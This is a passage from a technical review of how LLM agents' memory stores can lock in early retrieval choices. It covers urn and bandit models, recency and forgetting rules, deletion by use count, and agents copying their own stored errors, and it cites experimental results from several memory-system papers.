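Proportional retrieval lies between choosing at random and always choosing the leader. A single exponent r covers the whole range. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015) analyses a market, based on a model of Music Lab, in which customers try a product and then decide whether to buy it. Trying a product corresponds to retrieving a record, and buying it corresponds to a successful repair. If all products are equally visible, the probability that the next success belongs to record i is

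$$p_i = \frac{q_i\,w_i^{\,r}}{\sum_j q_j\,w_j^{\,r}}$$

where q_i is the record's success rate and w_i its weight. With r = 0, the agent ignores past success. With r = 1, this is the Pólya urn. As r grows, the agent retrieves the record with the most weight almost every time.

Below r = 1, early luck has no lasting effect. The shares settle where each record's share of new successes equals its share of existing weight, which makes the weights proportional to

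$$q_i^{1/(1-r)}$$

With r = 1/2, the weights are proportional to the squares of the success rates, so B ends up with 64 percent and A with 36 percent, whichever had the better start. At r = 1, the best product takes the whole market. Above r = 1, the market typically goes to a single product, and early history determines which one. With r = 2, A's tipping point is 57 percent of the weight. Above that, A's expected share of new successes exceeds its current share, so A tends to pull further ahead even though it is the worse record.

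Pemantle gives the matching results for equally good options, using a model of nerve cells in which one cell grows at a time and longer cells are more likely to grow next. The two sources together give the following results.

| Exponent r | Two equally good records | A succeeds 60 percent of the time, B 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Equal weights | B holds 64 percent of the weight |
| 1 | A random split that then stays fixed | B's share tends to 100 percent |
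| 2 | One record takes over, by chance | One record takes over, and it can be A |

A proof by Herman Rubin, which Pemantle describes, shows why the behavior changes sharply at r = 1. It gives each record its own clock. Suppose that every retrieval succeeds and that a record of weight w waits a random time, with mean 1/w^r, for its next unit of weight. The order in which the clocks ring then has the same probabilities as the draws from the urn. With r = 2, the expected waiting times are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. A record can therefore go through infinitely many retrievals in a finite time, and after some point every retrieval goes to the record that does this first. With r = 1, the expected waiting times 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so neither record can do this and both remain in use. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014)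 states the general condition that only one option keeps being drawn if the sum of these expected waiting times is finite.

The clocks also show why the first few tasks matter so much. With r = 2, the first wait makes up 61 percent of the expected total time. Accounting for success rates raises the expected total to 2.7 for A and 2.1 for B, so B is more likely to win. But one long first wait for B can easily cancel this advantage.

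Whether an early lead becomes permanent also depends on how much each new success counts. In the urn, each added ball matters less as the urn fills. Pemantle reviews a model of two competing investments in which each success instead moves a fraction of the other option's share to the successful one. If this fraction shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the worse option can take the entire share even though selection is still proportional. With a constant fraction of 0.2, for example, ten successes in a row for A reduce B's share from 50 to about 5 percent. The agent then rarely retrieves B, and after a few more successes for A it may never retrieve B again. A memory that favours recent results can thus get stuck on the worse option under a retrieval rule that would otherwise be safe.

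### Evidence that does not depend on retrieval

All of these loops depend on the agent learning about a record only by retrieving it, and even a little evidence from another source can change the outcome. Pemantle describes an urn in which each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other. This is almost a Pólya urn, but its shares always converge to one half instead of a random split.

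Crimes that residents report play this role in policing, because the reports arrive wherever the officer happens to be. Ensign and colleagues give the crimes that officers discover a weight of w_d and the crimes that residents report a weight of w_r, with the two adding up to 1. Assuming that both kinds of data reflect the true rates λ_A and λ_B, the long-run share x of option A satisfies

$$x = \frac{w_d\,x\,\lambda_A + w_r\lambda_A}{w_d\,\big(x\lambda_A + (1-x)\lambda_B\big) + w_r(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)}$$

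The numerator is the expected new weight for A, and the denominator is the expected new weight for both options. Only the terms with w_d depend on where the officer goes. In the Oakland example, weighting the two kinds of data equally lowers the larger share from 100 percent to about 60 percent, close to the 56.7 percent that matches the crime rates. Reports reduce the runaway effect, but removing it also requires correcting the discovered data.

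For the coding agent, the outside evidence could come from a nightly job that tests every stored repair on a sample of old bugs. Under proportional retrieval with λ_A = 0.6 and λ_B = 0.8, record A's long-run share is zero if the agent learns only from its own retrievals, 21 percent if the nightly tests have a weight of 0.1, and 39 percent if they have a weight of 0.5. The tests would therefore keep the worse record in use. Under the greedy rule, repeated tests move B's average towards 0.8 even if the agent never retrieves B, so B eventually overtakes A and the agent switches to B and stops using A. This works only if the tests measure what matters in real use.

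### When the quality itself drifts

So far the success rates have stayed fixed, and only the agent's estimates of them could go wrong. In Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, showing someone an item changes how much they like it. The authors write μ_t for a user's interest in one item at time t, which can be any positive or negative number, and assume that the system shows the item again and again without end. Each showing changes the interest by a random amount:

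$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + f(\mu_t, \xi_t)$$

The function f describes how the person reacts, and ξ_t is random noise drawn independently each time. The paper calls the interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it started, and proves two theorems about when this happens.

The theorem on weak degeneracy assumes a threshold. When the interest is at or above the threshold, there must always be some chance that it rises, and when it is at or below the threshold, some chance that it does not. A technical condition also rules out sudden jumps in the probability of a rise as the interest varies. Under these assumptions, the interest exceeds every bound, in one direction or the other, with probability 1, but it may keep coming back. For example, a walker who steps left or right on the toss of a fair coin meets the conditions, and travels arbitrarily far but returns to the start infinitely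 often.

Strong degeneracy means that the interest goes to plus or minus infinity and never comes back. The theorem shows that this happens with probability 1 under two further assumptions. The first is that no single step changes the interest by more than some fixed amount. The second is that showing the item raises the interest when it is already very high and lowers it when it is already very low, in both cases by at least some fixed amount on average.

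An agent's credit scores do not behave like this. With a learning rate of 0.2, a single failure lowers a credit of 0.999 to about 0.8, and on average the updates pull the score towards the record's true success rate. Credit scores do meet the paper's conditions for weak degeneracy, which cover bounded quantities by rescaling them, but this only means that long streaks will occasionally push a score very close to 0 or 1.

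For the strong theorem to apply to an agent, retrieval would have to change something real. It could change the content of the store. Let D be the number of stored repairs that raise a time limit minus the number that close connections. Suppose that the agent saves one repair per timeout and, once either kind is well ahead, copies the more common kind 90 percent of the time. D then changes by 1 per task and, once either kind is well ahead, moves away from zero by an average of 0.8 per task. This meets both of the theorem's assumptions, so one kind of repair outnumbers the other by an ever-growing margin. Retrieval could also change the codebase, if code written after many raised limits came to depend on slow responses, or the grading, if an agent that assesses its own work came to favour familiar repairs. A fixed cap on the size of the store would keep the margin from growing forever, but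 the store could still become almost full of one kind.

### How real memory stores differ

The models assume a fixed set of options, but most agents keep adding records, which could help. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues show that a system can limit how often it shows any one item if the number of items grows at least in proportion to time. In a smaller pool, some item must come up infinitely often. An agent that saves one record per task meets the growth condition. But new records add variety only if they differ from the old ones, and A2 is just another copy of A's repair.

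The greedy rule is also safer when there are very many options. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that it can then perform close to the theoretical optimum, provided it runs on a suitable random sample of them. If many options are nearly as good as the best, bad luck with a few does little harm, because others will start well. This may apply to a store with hundreds of independently written repairs, but not to one with hundreds of variations on a single repair.

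A size limit on the store creates another way for a lead to become permanent. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that add a summary after every task and must delete a record whenever the store is over capacity. One of the deletion rules it tests removes the least frequently used record. Under such a rule, the lead becomes permanent if B is behind when the store fills up, because B is deleted and can no longer be retrieved.

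Real tasks also vary, whereas the models present the same choice every time. This variety can replace deliberate experiments. If some timeouts resemble B's bug report much more closely than A's, the agent retrieves B for those and learns how well it works. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues cite proofs that the greedy rule does well when tasks are diverse enough, but these proofs also assume that success depends linearly on a task's features. With other patterns, using results from one option to judge another can backfire. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) describes a trap in which the first trials lead the algorithm to a wrong theory of how good the options are. The theory is still right about the option it ranks best, so the algorithm keeps choosing that option, keeps getting the results it predicted, and never discovers its errors about the others.

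Finally, relevance scores prevent most records from competing with each other. The agent in *MemQ* (2026) discards every record whose similarity to the task is below a threshold, then ranks the rest by a mix of similarity and learned value. A record about date formats therefore cannot displace B, however high its credit. The store behaves more like many small urns than one large one, and each small urn has far fewer tasks to correct its own early luck. If 10,000 tasks fall evenly into 100 unrelated groups, each group gets only 100 tasks. In the urn model, with success rates of 60 and 80 percent, the worse record's share after 100 tasks is roughly three times what it would be after 10,000.

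## Which memory designs favour what has already been retrieved?

An early lead can reinforce itself only if retrieving a record changes its chance of being retrieved later. A simple test is to retrieve one of two identical records and compare their scores on the next task. Under plain similarity search the scores are still equal, because they depend only on the vectors. Under a credit score, the retrieved record may score higher or lower than the other, since a failed repair lowers its credit. Many memory designs instead raise a record's score because it was retrieved, regardless of the outcome.

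### Fixed advantages in similarity search

Plain similarity search has no ranking loop, but it can still retrieve some records much more often than others. In high-dimensional spaces, some vectors are among the nearest neighbours of disproportionately many others, an effect called hubness. One cause is that some records point in roughly the same direction as the average task vector. If all vectors have length 1, a record's average cosine similarity over all tasks equals the dot product of its vector with the average task vector, so these records score fairly well across tasks. In the coding example, a general note on how to debug the application might be such a hub.

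Slight advantages of this kind matter because competing scores can be very close. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) shows that the cosine similarity of two independent, zero-centred random vectors with m coordinates typically differs from zero by about 1/√m, which is 0.036 for 768 coordinates, a common embedding size, and 0.018 for 3,072. In experiments with 500 artificial data points and up to 10,000 dimensions, the similarity scores lost contrast as the dimension grew, and the choice of nearest neighbours became biased. Artificial data isolate the effect of geometry but may overstate it for a real memory store, because related bug reports are far from independent.

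A hub has its advantage from the first task, and the advantage does not grow with use, so a high Gini coefficient of retrieval counts is not enough to show that a loop exists. If the designer adds a rule that rewards use, however, the hub starts with a lead. A useful side effect of close scores is that a slight change to the query can swap the first and second results, as Lopez Fune points out. Two wordings of the same bug report might then retrieve different records.

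### Recency since the last retrieval

*Generative Agents* (2023) describes characters in a simulated village, each controlled by a language model with its own memory store. To choose which memories a character should see, the system adds up three scores:

$$\text{score}_i = \text{recency}_i + \text{importance}_i + \text{relevance}_i$$

Relevance is cosine similarity. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives a memory when it is new. Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the character last retrieved the memory. The system rescales each score so that the lowest value in the store becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds the three. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

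A memory retrieved 10 hours ago has a recency of 0.951, and one retrieved 200 hours ago has 0.367. If these are the highest and lowest values in the store, rescaling widens the gap by turning them into 1 and 0. The memory retrieved less recently then needs a lead of more than one point in relevance and importance combined to rank higher. Relevance can contribute at most one point, so if both memories are equally important, it can at best tie. It may still reach the model, because the system includes as many top-ranked memories as fit in the context, but it often would not if the system retrieved only a small, fixed number.

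The rescaled recency gap between two memories stays the same while nothing is retrieved, because each hour multiplies every recency value by the same 0.995 and the rescaling cancels any common factor. But one retrieval restores a memory's recency to 1, and a hundred retrievals do no more than that, so a neglected memory catches up as soon as it is retrieved for any reason. New memories also start with high recency, so they always compete with older memories that are retrieved often. This makes the loop milder than an urn, where every success adds weight permanently.

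The rule suits its original purpose of keeping a character's attention on what happened a moment ago or that morning. The case for using it in a coding agent is weaker, because retrieving a repair does not make the repair any better. Counting the hours since a record's creation would still favour recent information without creating the loop.

### Strengthening through recall

Other designs borrow from research on human memory. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that people forget new material quickly at first and then more slowly, and that repetition slows the loss. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Meets Brain*, describe a related finding from neuroscience: recalling a memory opens a period in which the brain can strengthen, weaken or update it. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, turned the forgetting curve into a rule for a companion chatbot:

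$$R = e^{-t/S}$$

R is the record's retention, t is the time since its last recall, and S is its strength, which starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to S and resets t to 0. The system is less likely to forget a record with high retention. After five time units without a recall, a record with five earlier recalls (S = 6) has a retention of 0.435, while one never recalled (S = 1) has a retention of 0.007.

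The chatbot searches by plain similarity, so recall does not affect the ranking here. The loop arises because recall helps records survive, and only surviving records can be recalled. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) describes a stricter version that measures t in days and deletes every record whose retention falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a new record lasts 2.3 days without a recall, and each recall extends that period by 2.3 days.

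Under this rule, equally useful records can survive or disappear depending only on when they happen to be needed the first few times. Suppose a store holds many such records, each needed at random times, once every five days on average, and the agent recalls each one whenever it is needed. About 63 percent of the records disappear before their first recall. About 11 percent survive indefinitely, because the time they can last without being recalled keeps growing while the typical time between needs stays the same.

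Later designs give frequent recall less weight. In *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026), strength grows with the logarithm of the number of accesses, along with other factors such as importance. *FadeMem* (2026) raises a memory's strength v at each access by

$$\Delta v\,(1-v)\,e^{-n/N}$$

where Δv is the basic increase, n is the number of recent accesses and N controls how quickly the increases shrink. With N = 5, a memory with ten recent accesses gains only 14 percent of what it would gain with none, even at the same strength.

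Logarithmic growth in strength can change which records survive in the long run. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* classes a record as forgotten once its retention falls to 0.05. If strength were simply the natural logarithm of one plus the number of accesses, any record needed less than about once every three time units would eventually be forgotten, however often the agent had used it before. With the linear growth in Zhong and colleagues' rule, even a rarely needed record has some chance of lasting forever. The logarithm thus makes survival depend more on how often a record is needed and less on chance early retrievals, but it does not help a useful record that is rarely needed.

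A more basic problem is that recency and simple recall counts ignore results. Under Zhong and colleagues' rule, record A's strength rises by 1 even when the repair fails. Ignoring results removes the correction that kept retrieval from collapsing onto a few records in the *When to Forget* simulation. *Hierarchical Memory for High-Efficiency Long-Term Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) restores some of that correction by using the user's reaction. Approval raises the weight of the memory behind an answer, an objection lowers it, and without a reaction the memory fades as usual. The correction works only if the user notices the mistake.

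There is little evidence on how these rules affect an agent's work. Zhong and colleagues call their rule exploratory and highly simplified, and they designed it mainly to make a companion seem more natural. The tests of the edge-device companion did not simulate the passage of time, so its forgetting rule had no effect on the results.

### Systems that learn from their own retrievals

Three studies from 2026 go further and store past retrievals. All three report better answers, although the gains from the stored retrievals themselves are modest. None measured whether retrieval became concentrated on fewer records.

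Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents*, present REALM, which stores memories as a network. The links between memories have weights from 0 to 1. To answer a question, the system finds a few starting points and, if they are not enough, follows links to further memories. It gives each memory it reaches this way an access score:

$$s = 0.6\,\text{sim} + 0.4\,w - \text{decay}$$

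Here sim is the similarity between the question and the description of the link, w is the weight of the link, and decay is a penalty for memories from the wrong time. After each question, a language model reviews the memories retrieved together, at most ten, and may add, strengthen or weaken links among them. Strengthening a link with confidence c changes its weight from w to w + c(1 − w). If the model strengthens a link of weight 0.5 with confidence 0.8, the weight rises to 0.9, which adds 0.16 to the access score of the memory the link leads to.

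Memories retrieved together become easier to reach from one another, and memories that were not retrieved gain no links in this step. This loop is less automatic than one driven by a recall count, because the model can also weaken links that led to irrelevant material.

REALM answered 75.97 percent of questions correctly on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, which was 7.17 percentage points more than the best competing system. The loop accounts for only 2.01 points of that lead, because REALM still reached 73.96 percent with its link updates switched off. On LongMemEval the updates added 2.13 points, but the test favoured them because past use was bound to be a good guide to future need. That benchmark has only one question per history, so REALM first had to answer up to six practice questions, which were generated from the same conversations that contained the answer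 to the real one.

Song and colleagues also shuffled the order of the LoCoMo questions and found that accuracy hardly changed. The memories retrieved most often may still have differed between orders, as the Music Lab experiment would suggest. The closest Song and colleagues came to measuring concentration was to compare types of memory, such as events and facts. Each type's share of the retrieved memories was within 1.5 percentage points of its share of the store, but a few events could account for most of the retrieved events.

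The system in Feng, Ding and Fan (2026), in *The Retriever Should Remember*, resembles a recommender more closely. Similarity search first selects 200 candidate memories. A second language model could then rate the relevance of each candidate to the question, but 200 ratings per question are expensive. The system therefore keeps all past ratings in a large table with one row per memory and one column per question, and estimates the missing entries:

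$$\hat{R}_{i\tau} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_\tau + p_i^\top z_\tau$$

This is matrix factorization, a standard method for predicting how users will rate films they have not seen. μ is the average rating, α_i is how much higher or lower memory i tends to score than others, and β_τ is the same measure for question τ. The last term multiplies two short vectors learned from the table and captures which kinds of memory suit which kinds of question.

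The term α_i is the counterpart of a film's general popularity. A memory that received high ratings on earlier questions has an advantage on each new one. This advantage is limited because reaching the context does not raise a memory's rating, and a poor rating lowers its future estimates. After the first ten questions about each conversation, the system also uses half of its ratings on random candidates from outside the most similar group, so neglected memories can still be found relevant. Errors by the rating model are a greater concern. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates can spread these errors to questions for which the model never rated the memory.

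With ten memories in the context, accuracy on LoCoMo rose from 82.21 percent under similarity search to 88.83 percent. Rating all 200 candidates every time gave 91.62 percent but took about four times as many ratings. Without the estimated ratings, the system reached 86.04 percent, so the estimates appear to have added 2.79 points. Part of this difference may come from context length, because the version without estimates gave the model about five memories per question instead of ten. The memory store also stayed fixed, so the experiment did not test how new memories, which have no ratings yet, would fare against established ones.

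The simplest of the three ideas is to store past questions in the memory together with the evidence retrieved for them. He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) tried this as a proof of concept in *Memory Tax*, which also compared eleven memory systems with a plain search of the original conversation history and found that the plain search often did better. With past questions stored, a system that had to search several times to find something could later find it at once when asked a similar question. Only evidence that an earlier search found gains a second entry in the store this way.

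The researchers tested this with three memory systems on 934 questions about the preferences of simulated users. Accuracy rose from 46.7 to 46.8 percent for SimpleMem (about one question), from 48.2 to 49.1 percent for MemoryOS and from 42.1 to 45.7 percent for Mem-T. The share of questions that SimpleMem got wrong but plain search answered correctly also rose, from 11.2 to 12.1 percent. Searching the original history alongside the memory, which involves no loop, helped all three systems more, with gains of 2.9 to 6.9 points.

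### Deleting what is rarely retrieved

A memory store cannot grow forever, and the obvious records to delete are those the agent never uses. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that, at regular intervals, deletes every record retrieved no more than a set number of times since the last check. Their agent for health records checked every 200 tasks and deleted records that had not been retrieved. The agents for driving and for detecting network attacks checked every 300 tasks and deleted records retrieved at most once.

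The agent then permanently loses records it rarely retrieves, as it does when it deletes the least-used record from a full store. In the coding example with k = 1, record B might rank second to record A on every timeout bug for 200 tasks. The agent would then delete B, even though B is highly relevant and the better repair.

Even so, the rule worked well in the experiments. The table shows the results when the agents stored only successful attempts.

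| Agent | Records without deletion | Records with deletion | Success without deletion | Success with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 1,012 | 302 | 38.9% | 39.0% |
| Driving | 1,178 | 467 | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| Network attacks | 860 | 148 | 63.3% | 61.8% |

Deleting 60 to 83 percent of the agents' records lowered their success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. When a language model decided which attempts to store, the drop was between 0.7 and 1.1 points. The agents evidently did not need most of the deleted records, at least for the tasks in these tests.

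It is reasonable for an agent to keep the records it has used before, because it will probably need them again. He and colleagues argue that people's questions are not random, and that their interests, habits and past searches indicate what they will need. They describe memory as partly an implicit recommendation system. Similarly, a coding agent that works on one application will see some kinds of bug repeatedly. Discarding unused records also saves space.

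How well deletion by retrieval count works depends on what determined the counts. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, the agents ranked records by similarity to the task, so the counts mostly reflected which tasks came up. If the ranking favours records that have already been used, as it does in *Generative Agents*, the counts also reflect the system's own earlier choices, and deleting by count strengthens the loop.

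Records for rare tasks are especially at risk. Suppose each task has a 1 in 500 chance of needing a certain record. With a check every 200 tasks, the record has a 67 percent chance of going unused before each check, and about a 4 percent chance of surviving three checks. When the rare task appears, the agent will probably have to solve it from scratch, but such tasks are too rare to change the average much.

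Deleting records for poor results avoids this problem. Xiong and colleagues also tried a rule that deleted records only if they had been retrieved several times and had led to poor results on average. This rule leaves unused records alone, so record B would survive. With a reliable check of the results, success rose to 42.7 percent for health records, 51.8 percent for driving and 67.7 percent for network attacks. But the rule saves much less space, shrinking the three stores by only 12 to 28 percent.

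To test what happens when the work changes, the researchers also sorted the tasks for the health-record and driving agents into three groups of similar tasks and presented one group after another. Agents that used both deletion rules generally did about as well as they had with mixed tasks, and for health records using both rules beat deleting by results alone. Removing records that no longer matched the current work may have helped. But each group appeared only once, so the test did not show how the agents would perform if an earlier kind of task came back after they had deleted its records.

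## How do an agent's own outputs change what it retrieves later?

An agent that saves its work adds to the collection it will search later. These additions can change which records reach the model, even if the retriever doesn't rank records higher for having been used. In the content loop, the agent imitates a retrieved record and stores a similar result, so it retrieves both for the next similar task. After enough repetitions, near-copies of one solution can fill all k retrieval slots.

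### How copies crowd out an alternative

Suppose the coding agent retrieves four records per task, and its store holds only two records of timeout repairs. The repair in record A raises the time limit, and the one in record B closes open database connections. The sales page times out once a month, and each bug report has a similarity of 0.96 to A, 0.80 to B and at most 0.60 to any record of an unrelated bug. Each month the agent follows the most similar record, raises the limit, passes the tests and stores a new record, which has a similarity of 0.99 to the next month's report.

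| Month | Records retrieved, closest first | Timeout repairs that raise the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, two unrelated | 1 of 2 |
| 2 | A2, A, B, one unrelated | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | A3, A2, A, B | 3 of 4 |
| 4 | A4, A3, A2, A | 4 of 4 |

In the fourth month, B is still in the store and its similarity is still 0.80, but four records now rank above it. A larger k only delays B's exclusion from the results, which happens after k − 1 copies of A. If the agent had closed the connections in the first month and kept following the closest precedent, copies of B would eventually have pushed out A.

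The alternative may lose influence before it disappears from the context. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) argues that a model treats any stored facts in its prompt as true and tends to stay consistent with them, whichever facts the search selects. Its experiments compared only supplying all facts with supplying none, so they did not test the claim about selection.

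Several memory systems already filter out near-copies. *MemHarness* (2026) describes a system that can reject a new entry whose cosine similarity to an existing entry exceeds 0.85, and that removes near-duplicates from search results. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes a similar filter with a threshold of 0.93, meant to stop the same high-scoring memories from dominating the context. What these filters reject depends on which text they compare. A filter that compared only bug reports would reject a new and better repair for the sales page, because a similar report is already stored.

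*Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (2026) offers some evidence that redundancy in memory hurts agents' performance. The researchers grouped similar entries into clusters to produce memories of different sizes. Retrieved records matched the task more closely as the memory grew, but the agents performed best with a memory of intermediate size.

### Copying in three agents

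Whether the content loop helps or harms an agent depends on what the agent stores. Xiong and colleagues tested this in the three agents from their deletion experiments, using 2,392 questions about health records, 2,000 driving tasks and 1,200 samples of network traffic. Each agent started with 100 or 180 records and followed one of four rules for adding more. The strictest rule simulated human review by comparing each attempt with the known correct answer.

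| What the agent adds to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Every attempt | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Attempts a language model approves | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Attempts that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, although the difference was negligible for network attacks. With the strict rule, the health-record agent had fewer than half as many records as when it stored everything, and was about three times as accurate. Storing only what a language model approved nearly doubled that agent's accuracy compared with a fixed memory, but made the driving agent perform worse. The driving agent's initial records contained correct paths, so a lenient filter diluted good examples with poor ones.

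To measure experience-following, the researchers compared each task and output with those in the retrieved records. For the health-record agent, which answers questions by writing programs, they used a tool that detects copied code. They found that similar tasks tended to have similar outputs, but this correlation alone does not prove copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

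A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same records but replaced the stored paths with the correct ones. Its performance improved at once, so the content of the records affected its output. When the agent stored every attempt, or every attempt a language model approved, the gap between the two versions widened over time. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation, in which the agent repeats a stored error, stores the result and repeats it again. The gap closed under the strict rule, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own paths than with the correct ones. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) traced wrong answers that entered a memory and resurfaced in later conversations, and found that their persistence depended on how the memory was organised.

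Xiong and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, for most of their runs. They repeated part of the driving experiment with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and again found experience-following and better results with strict selection. The repeated runs did not include the rule that stores everything, so they do not show whether an unfiltered memory harms stronger models as much.

The later paper *Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) supports selective storage, but it also used a small model, Qwen3-8B. On a test of using software tools, the agent succeeded in 40.33 percent of attempts without memory, 40.83 percent when it stored lessons from every task, and 44.33 percent when it stored lessons only from successes. Storing lessons from every task therefore removed almost all the benefit of memory. A fixed set of lessons did as well as selective storage, at 44.50 percent.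 Selection avoided the harm from storing everything, but the added lessons brought no gain over the fixed set until the researchers also had the agent retry failed tasks and delete unhelpful lessons.

Retrieved memory can make stronger models perform worse. *REM* (2026) reports testing one coding memory with five models. The three weaker models solved 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points more tasks with a summary document from the memory, while the two strongest did worse under every memory condition. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5 to 39.4 percent. The pattern persisted when the researchers supplied an ideal document, which suggests that the memory displaced the model's own better reasoning. Each model had only one run, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

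### Where the loop leads

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, found that when an agent copies its own errors, its memory store tends to end up either mostly right or mostly wrong, rather than getting steadily worse. They invented a company and a figure about it, so that no model could know the answer from training. The store began with ten records, nine of which had one digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, the agent read eight randomly chosen records, answered a question about the figure and stored its answer. Of 220 runs, 173 ended with a mostly false store, 39 with a mostly correct one and 8 in between.

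The model's contribution to this outcome is its copy function γ(φ), the probability that it gives a false answer when a share φ of the records it reads is false. Let f be the false share of the whole store, n the number of records, and γ̄(f) the average of the copy function over random selections from the store. The expected change in f per step is then approximately

$$\frac{\bar{\gamma}(f) - f}{n}$$

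The share of false answers in the store tends to grow when the agent gives false answers more often than they occur there. This tendency applies only to the next step, and random selection can still send a run the other way. The first steps matter most. In an initial set of 15 runs, the state after two steps predicted 12 of the outcomes.

Runs split into two groups because the more often a model reads an error, the more likely it is to repeat it. When the researchers replaced the model with a rule that gave false answers at a fixed rate, regardless of the records, many runs ended between the two groups. Prior knowledge offers some protection. In a version with real facts, models that read only false records repeated the error 71 percent of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41 percent of the time for those they knew best. But with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more capable model, the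 store still ended mostly false in all 20 runs.

These rates apply to random retrieval. When the researchers ranked records by embedding similarity instead, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell by 50 percentage points if one in ten of the store's initial records was false, and rose by 7 points if nine in ten were.

In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) found a similar split using ordinary search methods and real questions. Over ten rounds, five language models answered questions using retrieved documents, and the researchers added each round's answers to the collection before the next. By the last round, the top five documents almost always contained the correct answer when the model answered correctly, and almost never did when it answered incorrectly. The documents also became more alike, and very few questions still switched between right and wrong. The overall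 share of correct answers barely changed, so tracking that number alone would not have revealed the loop.

The process resembles model collapse, in which a model trained on the output of earlier models gradually loses rare kinds of content. Unlike model collapse, the content loop leaves the weights unchanged, so emptying the store restores the original agent. The correct records may also survive. In Chen, Chen and colleagues' experiment, the store kept its original correct record, but it held 160 records by the end, so a random selection of eight included the original only 5 percent of the time.

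The timing of checks matters because early steps have so much influence. Chen, Chen and colleagues gave the agent a limited number of verified answers to store. Most of the stored answers ended up false in 3 of 15 runs when the verified answers came first, in 6 when they came last, and in 7 without them. A coding team with little time for review would therefore do best to check the first repairs of each kind.

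Checking facts for consistency is easier than checking whether they are true, but it can increase the share of false facts in memory. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) describes a filter that admits a fact only if the model produces it consistently. On two benchmarks of real conversations, it reduced the share of false facts in memory by 31.8 and 26.6 percent. In Chen, Chen and colleagues' experiment, a similar filter raised the false share to about 99 percent for every model, because it admitted answers that agreed with the false majority and rejected corrections. Consistency is useful evidence only while the agent's sources are mostly right. The next section examines a related weakness in the credit scores an agent assigns to its own work.

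### Faulty rules that return

Many agents store rules, summaries or skills derived from past attempts as well as the attempts themselves. Suppose the coding agent derives the rule "if a page times out, raise the time limit" from record A. It applies the rule to the next timeout, and the trajectory shows a raised limit followed by a passing test. Even if a developer then deletes the rule, the agent can infer it again from that trajectory. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. It differs from error propagation in that the agent writes the error down as a new rule instead of reusing the old one.

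Anti-Persistence, a proposed remedy, stores trajectories and outcomes but no rules. For each task, the agent either reads the retrieved trajectories directly or has a language model turn them into action patterns, a strategy or a list of mistakes to avoid. It chooses among these options mainly by how well each worked on similar tasks, and discards any generated guidance after the task.

The researchers ran every method for ten rounds. In each round the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory, and they then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. The researchers used 134 household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), 100 shopping requests (WebShop) and 60 science tasks (ScienceWorld). The table gives average success rates after the tenth round. Reflexion is an older method in which an agent writes critiques of its failed attempts.

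| Model and benchmark | Anti-Persistence | Trajectories only | Rules only | Both | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 30.6% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 47.3% |
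| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 52.6% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 33.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 97.3% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 53.3% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 54.1% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 44.5% |

Anti-Persistence had the highest average in seven of the nine settings. With Gemma, Reflexion did slightly better on ALFWorld, and storing both trajectories and rules did better on ScienceWorld. Some leads, such as the one-point lead with Llama on WebShop, are small compared with the variation between the three runs per setting. Adding stored rules to trajectories lowered the success rate in seven settings.

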